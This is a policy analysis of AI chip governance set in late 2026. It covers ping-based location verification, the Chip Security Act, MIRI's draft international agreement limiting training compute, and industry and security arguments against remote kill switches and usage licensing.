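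Suppose an owner declares that a chip is in Singapore, and the chip answers a server there in 5 milliseconds. Over optical fiber, the chip must be within 500 km of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, and even the southern tip of China's Hainan island is almost 2,000 km away. A smuggler might use radio links, which carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second. That would raise the limit to 750 km, which is still far short of China.

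But a chip in Kuala Lumpur, only about 300 km from Singapore, could pass the same test. Requiring an answer within 1 millisecond would rule out Kuala Lumpur, but not the data centres in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore. Some honest owners would also fail a tight limit, because cables rarely run straight, networks get congested and the chip needs time to sign its answer. A fast answer can prove that a chip is near the server, but a slow one is only a reason for an inspector to check where the chip is.

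Sending a random number each time stops the owner from preparing answers in advance. Routing the messages through a relay in Singapore doesn't help a smuggler either, because the relay still has to fetch the signature from wherever the chip is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that delay-based checks are harder to fake than GPS and, though much less precise, still precise enough for export controls.

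The method needs a key that the chip's owner cannot copy. Otherwise, the owner could put a copy on a cheap computer in Singapore and run the chip anywhere. The chip also needs a network connection, which secure "air-gapped" data centres deliberately lack, and someone has to run trusted servers near the places where chips are supposed to be. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes an accuracy of about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET figure of about 20 miles at best. On the fibre calculation, those distances correspond to round trips of 0.8 and 0.3 milliseconds, so a server several hundred kilometres away could not come close to either level of accuracy on its own.

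CSET's researchers compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation pings. They found that only physical inspections and pings were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of the more than 10 million scenarios the researchers simulated. Feldgoise still recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result, and warned that pings have serious limitations.

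### The H100 prototypes and Nvidia's own software

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reports that working prototypes of ping-based verification run on Nvidia's H100. It gives no date, measured error or results from attempts to fool them. The prototypes therefore support the claim that the method needs no new hardware, but not that it would work against smugglers.

The industry has been inconsistent about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, discussed the issue with MIT Technology Review in November. Foster said Nvidia's representatives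 had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Nvidia had announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a free service that lets customers monitor their GPUs. It uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at a company with customers in Malaysia, who was worried about delays for honest buyers but would adopt the tool if it helped them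 get approval.

The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is fewer than the number that smugglers took into China in 2024 by the estimate above. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, no list of the chips it applies to and no consequence for companies that refuse. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. A well-resourced adversary might still make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't. Operators who have decided to break the rules have little reason to install the tool, unless they need Nvidia's approval for their next order.

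### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. On 28 June, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered another version as an amendment to the House's annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gives the Commerce Department 210 days after enactment to recommend "chip security mechanisms", 270 days to propose regulations and a year to make them final. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar) has a similar timetable, describing checks that governments could put in place in about a year.

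Pings are only one way to comply. The amendment also accepts periodic on-site audits, periodic statements from a reliable company (usually an American one) that it still controls all its chips, and other methods that Commerce finds convincing. An air-gapped data centre could therefore rely on inspectors. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic" in the March version, which the June text keeps. Predictable inspections give an owner time to bring in borrowed chips or move suspicious ones out. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by arriving at short notice.

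The June wording is looser than the March wording in at least one respect. The committee's bill told Commerce to require verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while Huizenga's amendment requires it only to the extent consistent with the department's own recommendations. The officials who write those recommendations would therefore largely decide how strict the rule is. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.

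Several limits in the amendment matter for open-weight models. It covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, which leaves out gaming cards and desktop computers. It does not apply to chips inside the United States, and it does not direct Commerce to require location checks that would need physical changes to the hardware.

The same list includes a clause on kill switches. It provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip refuse to work outside a permitted area.) The clause prevents anyone from reading the Act as an instruction to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid Commerce to require one on its own initiative. A neighbouring clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers under the Export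 Control Reform Act of 2018. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund therefore overstates the clause's effect when it describes the bill as banning kill switches. A company fighting a kill switch requirement in court could still cite the clause as evidence of what Congress intended.

This distinction has some practical importance for a later stage of the bill. Within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that, Commerce would have to assess possible improvements to the mechanisms, including ways to prevent tampering and "any other method" the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The June text does not name workload verification, which would check what kind of computation a chip is doing, but "any other method" is broad enough to include it. Commerce could then require the improved mechanisms on exported chips within two years of completing an assessment.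 If the bill became law in December 2026, the first assessment would be due by December 2028. If Commerce finished it that month, it could impose requirements based on it until December 2030.

In mid-July, Senate leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chips for China to their defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Beijing objected within days, as *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle inside Congress until he approved the additions on 3 December. Faisal reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to them and that negotiators expected to release the combined defence bill within days.

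As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not yet law and its final text is not public. Huizenga's amendment is a better guide to that text than the 2025 bill or the March committee version, but negotiators may have changed any of the clauses described here. The defence authorisation bill that carries the Act is likely to pass, since Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

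### What location data would add to a shutdown

To stop people from running a particular published model, a government would first need to know where to send officials. No register of downloads exists, but Huizenga's amendment would allow the Commerce Department to keep a register of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and to require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. This provision fits poorly with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's assurance that location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion or tampering.

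With such a register, officials could list the foreign sites large enough to run a demanding model. They could ask the host government to inspect a site, or ask an electricity or network company to disconnect it. The address would have to come from sales records and audits, because a ping accurate to 20 miles cannot distinguish one building in Singapore from another. The ping would show that the chips had not left the area since the last audit.

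The register would not show what the chips were doing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that the software could not reveal which models a chip is training or what data it is processing, and this is a large part of why owners might accept it. This limit also means that a data centre running a forbidden model would look the same as one running a hospital's software. On smuggling, Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly notes that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Officials would still have to question the operator or examine the machines.

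A location check also cannot force a chip to respond. An owner who unplugs the network cable can keep running a downloaded model, and the authorities would have only the chip's last known location. Under usage licensing, the same chip would eventually stop working. If the chip were in China, the American government might know roughly where it was but have no way to reach it. The register would also miss many of the machines on which people run open models, because the bill omits American data centres and consumer hardware. US authorities do, however, have other legal means of finding large domestic data centres.

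Location data would be most useful for a small number of large sites in cooperative countries, such as those that train models.

### Whether a location check leads to an off-switch

Some critics think that requiring chips to report their location would be a step toward disabling them. They compare the requirement to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages, which the government abandoned after a backlash. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, asks whether controls embedded in chips would preserve global trust in American technology. If foreign buyers expect location reporting to lead to remote disablement, they may not care much about the difference between the two.

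A location check gives each chip a protected identity, regular exchanges of signed messages with an outside server and an entry in an official register. A licensing scheme needs most of the same machinery, plus a meter and a way to halt the chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that mature methods can already restrict where someone uses a chip as well as show where it went.

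Supporters reply that the important difference from a kill switch is that location checks cannot disable a chip. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, location software would run separately from the chip's other work, under the owner's control, and could not slow the chip or switch it off even if someone moved it to a forbidden country. The Clipper Chip required special hardware and secret algorithms, whereas a software update could add location pings openly. Chip companies already collect more revealing information, such as power consumption, which can indicate when a customer is training a model.

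This reply is convincing about the software that supporters describe. Any later off-switch would depend on the manufacturer's ability to sign new firmware, which exists with or without a location check, so the bill adds less to the danger than the Clipper comparison implies. The reply is less convincing about politics, because Foster, who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate.

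## The case for a shutdown by international agreement

Foster's planned licensing bill could bind American companies and their customers, but not China, which is expanding its own AI chip production. Some researchers therefore argue that chip controls can halt dangerous AI only if the main chip-making and chip-owning states apply them together. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods.

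In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's draft agreement in fifteen articles, with notes on each. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

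The plan builds on two earlier papers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveyed how governments could check each other's compliance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "pause button" for large training runs and took most of its mechanisms from that survey. The three papers therefore share many assumptions, and their agreement is weak evidence that the plan would work.

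### Limits on training runs and clusters

MIRI's draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums and multiplications that a chip performs. It sets three limits:

- Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, nobody may do further training on a model that existed before the agreement.
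- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, nobody may train a model at all, apart from exemptions for uses such as medical technology.

By the 6 × N × D rule, training a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about six times the upper limit. A developer who stayed within the limit could train a model of only about 11 billion weights on the same data. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B also exceeded the limit, at roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computation.

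The draft also limits the chips anyone may keep outside monitored sites to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, counting both speed and memory. That is two standard eight-GPU servers, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their GPUs draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a shorter guide to the draft that keeps the same thresholds, compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Running at half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to pass the reporting limit and two years to reach the upper limit.

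Al Ramiah and colleagues give much higher figures as examples: 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a training run and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second for a cluster. The cluster figure corresponds to about 101,000 H100s, which would cost around $3 billion at the same price per chip. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act already places extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and that a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required cloud companies to report clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. Developers could go on training and publishing open-weight models the size of DeepSeek-R1 under a ceiling of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but not under MIRI's.

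### Registers and monitored sites

Once the agreement took effect, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and submit a register to a new international technical body. The register would list the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. Governments would also have to bring the clusters into declared sites within the same 120 days. A large data centre could stay where it was, under the same owner. Small clusters might have to move to a larger site, where their owners would use them remotely.

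Officials would look for undeclared clusters by combining sales records with satellite images, electricity data, interviews and tip-offs. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Larger clusters are easier to find, and they reach the training limits sooner. Scher and colleagues estimate both times, again assuming that the chips run at half speed:

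| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | When officials could register such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | just over a day | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | just over a day | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

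The last column conflicts with the agreement's deadline. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s, but the authors expect those near that size to take until the second year.

At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the operators' declared jobs. They could also obstruct large training runs by slowing the connections between groups of chips, as in CNAS's bandwidth bottlenecking. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to turn the chips off.

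Off-switches are an optional part of this plan. The draft permits remote deactivation as one way of controlling declared clusters, and its notes suggest two further measures for countries worried that another might withdraw. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or all new chips could need continuing licences from several governments. The agreement itself omits both measures to keep it minimal. Al Ramiah and colleagues make licensing more central, along with chips that stop after a fixed number of operations. MIRI's version could begin with inspectors and circuit breakers.

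### Inspections and responses to cheating

A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. Each country would face at most 20 inspections a year. Approval would require consensus on an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, is better because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

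An accused country would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft lets a member sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware if it has credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. The member doesn't need the council's approval first, but the council reviews the action afterwards. Since the two leading powers can block inspections of themselves, each would depend heavily on its own spies and the threat of attack to hold the other to the agreement.

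### How soon a halt could begin

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start at once if inspectors had access to the data centres. They also consider limiting network speed, which would take only small changes to existing equipment. Most of the other methods they reviewed need years of research. One version of flexHEG, the secure processor that checks an AI chip's activity, might take less than two years to design and test, after which engineers could fit it to existing chips.

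A year later, Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress on controls built into chips. They adopted the estimate in CNAS's 2024 report that mechanisms able to resist secret cheating by a government would take two to five years, but counted those years from the date of their own paper. Less secure versions might take months. Fitting the mechanisms to chips that officials had already located could take another one or two years.

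Ansari reached a similar conclusion in April 2026, finding that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. Monitoring electricity use is already good enough to spot large clusters. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Ansari suggests that treaty hardware need not prevent tampering as long as inspectors can detect it, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use. That standard makes the engineering easier, but it only works for chips that inspectors can visit.

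### What a halt would do about released models

Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement could not stop people from using models whose weights are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Their draft agreement allows monitored sites to keep running old models and exempts smaller clusters.

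The limit of 16 GPUs makes it slow to train a powerful model but hardly restricts running one. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each. Alternatively, each GPU could run its own copy of the 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits.

Monitoring inference is harder than monitoring training, even in large data centres, because governments would have to know about every copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring it closely. This could work for a company's private model, but not once the weights are published. Al Ramiah and colleagues avoid the difficulty by aiming to stop dangerous models before anyone deploys them.

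The argument for a training halt is that it would limit how capable open models can become, even if every existing copy kept running. Nobody could legally train a larger successor. Users could still adapt a model, but the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP cap on further training would limit them to about 240 billion tokens for the 70-billion-weight model. Defenders would also face a more predictable threat. They could use the best available models to find and repair software flaws that attackers with the same models might exploit. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful about biological weapons, against which defences may never catch up.

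This is a good reason to want a halt early, but people could still modify and improve existing models during the freeze. Removing a model's safety training takes far less than 240 billion tokens of further training. People could also make an old model more useful without training it, through better prompts and supporting software, and under the draft a technical body would watch for such gains. Better training methods are a larger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a single H100 could do what 16 do now after about two and a half years. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips. This ban is probably its most controversial provision, and such research would be much harder to police than a data centre.

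A halt also does nothing about a released model that is already dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once such a model exists, governments must control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive measures. They judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. Models have become far more capable since then, and developers can publish more of them before any agreement takes effect. The agreement would mainly help against a released model because most AI chips would be at known sites, where officials could order operators to stop running the model. The remaining copies would have to run on small clusters and consumer hardware.

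### Whether rivals would join and comply

The usual objection is that China or the United States would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. Their conference paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), still found no political will for one in July 2026. MIRI replies that political will is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or near miss could change minds quickly. Crises have done so on other policies, but that is no reason to expect it here. A crisis might also involve a model that people had already downloaded, and a training halt would then come too late to stop it.

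For other countries, the draft relies on incentives. Members could buy AI chips and run large clusters under supervision, while outsiders would normally get neither chips nor the machines to make them. A country that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its clusters. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, poses a diplomatic problem because China does not recognise it as a state. The draft proposes copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty is a mixed precedent, since India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea left it to do the same.

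Cheating would be easiest on a small scale. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If officials hid 1,000 of these chips, 1% of the lower figure, they could reach the upper training limit in 12 days. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily inspectors could find a site of that size. Scher and Thiergart add that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on one large training run.

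The authors answer that a secret project also needs people. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps only hundreds essential to the most advanced work, so intelligence agencies could track many of them. Member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The low training limit also provides a safety margin, since a country that slightly exceeded it would still be well short of the largest models in use today. These arguments are reasonable for a project that needs tens of thousands of chips, but the margin shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

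### Where governments stood in late 2026

The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but not on a halt. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the two countries announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference between them is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (11 November 2026). MIRI's suggested route to an agreement includes a similar channel in its second stage, before negotiations on training limits.

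UN efforts are also at an early stage. GDN Online reported that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, was not meant to produce a treaty. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed shared regional pools of GPUs for poorer countries. Inspectors could monitor a few pools more easily than many scattered clusters, but a halt would then need more governments to cooperate.

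The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His proposal comes closest to MIRI's on verification, though in Xinhua's account he did not call for a training halt or controls on chips. The American government has so far preferred a lighter approach. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes an agreement that AI executives signed with Trump in September as mainly self-regulation.

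Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act contains the chip register closest to becoming law. That register leaves out chips inside the United States, so China would have little reason to accept it as the basis for a treaty.

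## The case against remote off-switches

Usage licences, location checks and MIRI's treaty would all give outsiders some control over chips that other people have bought. Chipmakers and security specialists object because they think an off-switch would make chips less safe and harder to sell. Open-source advocates object because they want anyone to be able to run a published model, but their best-known statements are about restrictions on models and don't discuss chips.

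### Nvidia's security argument

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) states that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Tom's Hardware identified the writer as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, and noted that the White House was then considering chip tracking. Nvidia also had Chinese customers to reassure, because in July China's internet regulator had summoned the company over claims that the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, could be tracked or remotely disabled. The Center for Strategic and International Studies traces those claims to American experts.

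Reber's main argument is that a function for stopping chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who learned to operate it could use it. Nvidia's GPUs work in CT scanners, air-traffic radar, traffic-management systems, self-driving cars and supercomputers, so one flaw could affect all of them. Security engineers normally practise defence in depth, layering several safeguards so that the failure of one does not bring down the system. Reber thinks a hard-wired switch would instead create a single point of failure. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors, governments and industry worked together to remove the risk, and Reber sees no sense in deliberately adding another.

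Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy applies this argument to the Chip Security Act. American and allied governments buy the same chips as everyone else, so an adversary who broke the security mechanism could find out where sensitive systems are, or perhaps shut them down, which could kill people if the systems had no backup. Even if a later design fixed the flaw, older chips might keep it for as long as they ran, and security teams already struggle with equipment that manufacturers no longer support.

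O'Grady sees the bill as likely to lead to a kill switch because the Senate version required officials to study ways of modifying illicitly acquired chips. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, says opponents misrepresent it by saying it calls for kill switches.

The worry that hackers could exploit an off-switch has a precedent at the National Security Agency. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a House subcommittee that the agency had kept software flaws secret for its own spying, and that criminals and hostile states later found and used them. AI makes it easier to search for flaws, so several people are more likely to find the same one. Guariglia was not discussing chips, but a regulator likewise could not count on friendly researchers being the first to find a weakness in an off-switch.

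How far these arguments apply to usage licensing depends on the design. Reber objects to controls that can "remotely disable GPUs without user knowledge and consent". Petrie's chips do not obey remote shutdown commands. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could keep forbidden chips running, but would have to get a harmful licence onto each machine to stop other people's chips. In the firmware design, a forged licence with the highest possible serial number would do this, because the chip would then reject every later licence. An attacker could instead stop the regulator from issuing licences. If licences lasted seven days and their renewal dates were spread evenly, a one-day outage would stop about one chip in seven, unless owners kept a spare licence ready. The licensing service would therefore be a single point of failure, though it could have backups.

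Nvidia's chips already depend on a single point of trust, because they accept firmware signed with the company's key. Anyone who stole that key could sign an update that disabled the chips. The owner would still have to install the update, whereas a licensed chip stops working if its owner does nothing. A rule for data-centre chips would leave out the cars and game consoles on Reber's list of civilian systems, but many hospitals and public services use data centres too.

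Reber and O'Grady both cite the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with a back door for the government. In 1994 Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher, showed that users could forge the data field that gave the government access, and so keep the encryption while locking the government out. O'Grady mistakenly writes that the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the back door. Clipper is therefore better evidence that owners would get around an off-switch than that hackers would take one over.

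### Remote wipe and the car dealer

Some supporters of off-switches say people already accept something similar in their phones, which owners can lock or erase remotely after a theft. Reber replies that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Reber compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake in case they decide the buyer shouldn't be driving.

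Phone owners control remote wipe and use it against thieves, whereas a regulator would use an off-switch on AI hardware against its owner. People will even accept a compulsory switch if they control it. A 2014 California law required smartphone makers to include one and turn it on by default, but let users disable it.

Control over the switch matters less for security. A phone obeys an erase command sent through its maker's servers, so an intruder who got into the owner's account could erase the phone. Reber's example of the car dealer also has real counterparts. Some American dealers and lenders fit cars with a device that stops the engine from starting if the buyer misses payments. In 2010 a former employee of a dealership in Austin, Texas, used its system to disable more than 100 customers' cars. Buyers who had knowingly agreed to the device were no safer, because consent can make a switch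 legitimate but doesn't protect it from intruders.

Reber's word "optional" is harder to apply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund leaves the word out when it quotes his sentence about software features to support location checks. Those checks would not be optional, because they would be a legal condition of export. Nvidia has also weakened the distinction by requiring foreign neoclouds to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, although the tool cannot disable a chip.

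A publicly documented usage licence would meet Reber's demand for knowledge. It would also meet the demand for consent in a weak sense, since buyers could read the terms before paying. But if every American supplier had to impose the same terms, buyers who rejected them would have to buy foreign chips or go without.

### Cost and foreign buyers

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, responded to the RAND and CNAS proposals soon after they appeared. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI* (March 2024), Castro notes that offline licensing could disable chips that an Indian company, for example, had resold to a Chinese firm. But Castro objects that Washington could also shut down every honest buyer's chips.

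Castro expects even close allies to dislike an American switch in their computers, and asks how Americans would feel in the same position. Americans have worried about TikTok and Chinese drones, and about whether China could remotely disable connected cars on American roads or cranes in American ports. CSIS draws a parallel with the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worry about American control through its software.

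Castro also predicts considerable costs for chipmakers but gives no figure. For location checks, CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million, so the checks would add at most 2.7% to that in the first year. An off-switch built into the circuits would cost more, since major design changes usually take two to three years to develop and validate. Petrie's blocks would use only about 0.5% of an H100's transistors, but O'Grady warns that even a slight loss of performance has a large effect across many chips. Nobody has published a reliable total, and Castro's argument about foreign buyers' trust is stronger than the one about cost.

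The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that verification would help exports by letting American companies sell more chips to trusted partners. Without it, the Fund says, the government must either tolerate smuggling or block sales to whole regions, which pushes those countries towards Chinese technology. This argument is persuasive for location checks but less so for off-switches, because a foreign government that fears American power over its computers would have more to fear from a licence than from a location check. Such a government might still accept the licence if it had no other source of chips, and the Fund says that China cannot yet meet world demand. America's advantage in supply will shrink as Chinese production grows.

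Other researchers would try to win trust through the design. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes fully open-source mechanisms for international agreements, so that every party could audit them. An audit could show a buyer what the mechanism can do, but the buyer would still have to trust whoever held the keys.

Castro finds another of RAND's proposals, called "fixed set", much narrower and less controversial. It would let a chip communicate only with a pre-authorised group of chips, or only below a set limit. Like bandwidth bottlenecking, it would hinder large clusters but not a model that runs on one GPU.

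### The open letter of July 2026

The open-source side made its most prominent statement during a dispute over Chinese models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the dispute was triggered by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as leading American ones. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using such models. On 24 July, Jensen Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter against restrictions.

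The letter had 25 signers that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend. By 2 August the letter had 235 signers (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The list of signers published with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the Linux Foundation, Hugging Face, and the makers of Ollama and LM Studio, programs that run models on home computers.

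The letter's signers ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. They don't mention off-switches in chips. They concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Supporters of off-switches base their argument on the same fact, so a company could sign the letter and still favour licensed chips.

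Anthropic did not sign. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. Amodei thinks that stopping American businesses from using open models would do little for safety, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The statement calls for three other measures:

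- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, with a crackdown on smuggling;
- stopping industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one;
- compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He disagrees with it over whether open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and whether wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He supports export controls on chips but does not propose off-switches. He would rely on testing because nobody can withdraw weights after release.

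Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, in a deal the companies expect to complete in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, 2026, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*). *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says the Justice Department is looking into whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has never released an open-weight one (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has criticised both industries. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him accusing the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes him as saying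 that companies "turn a blind eye" to chip smuggling because it is profitable.

Three other organisations that defend open models also made statements in 2026. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticised the June export directive that led Anthropic to disable two of its models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, set out an open-source AI strategy in *Owners, not renters* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used an open model to investigate the July break-in.

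| Statement | Main subject | Position on off-switches in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Castro, March 2024 | The RAND and CNAS licensing proposals | Against |
| Center for Cybersecurity Policy, 2025 | The Chip Security Act | Against |
| Nvidia, August 2025 | Kill switches in GPUs | Against |
| Mozilla, January 2026 | Open-source AI strategy | None |
| EFF, June 2026 | Export controls on AI models | None |
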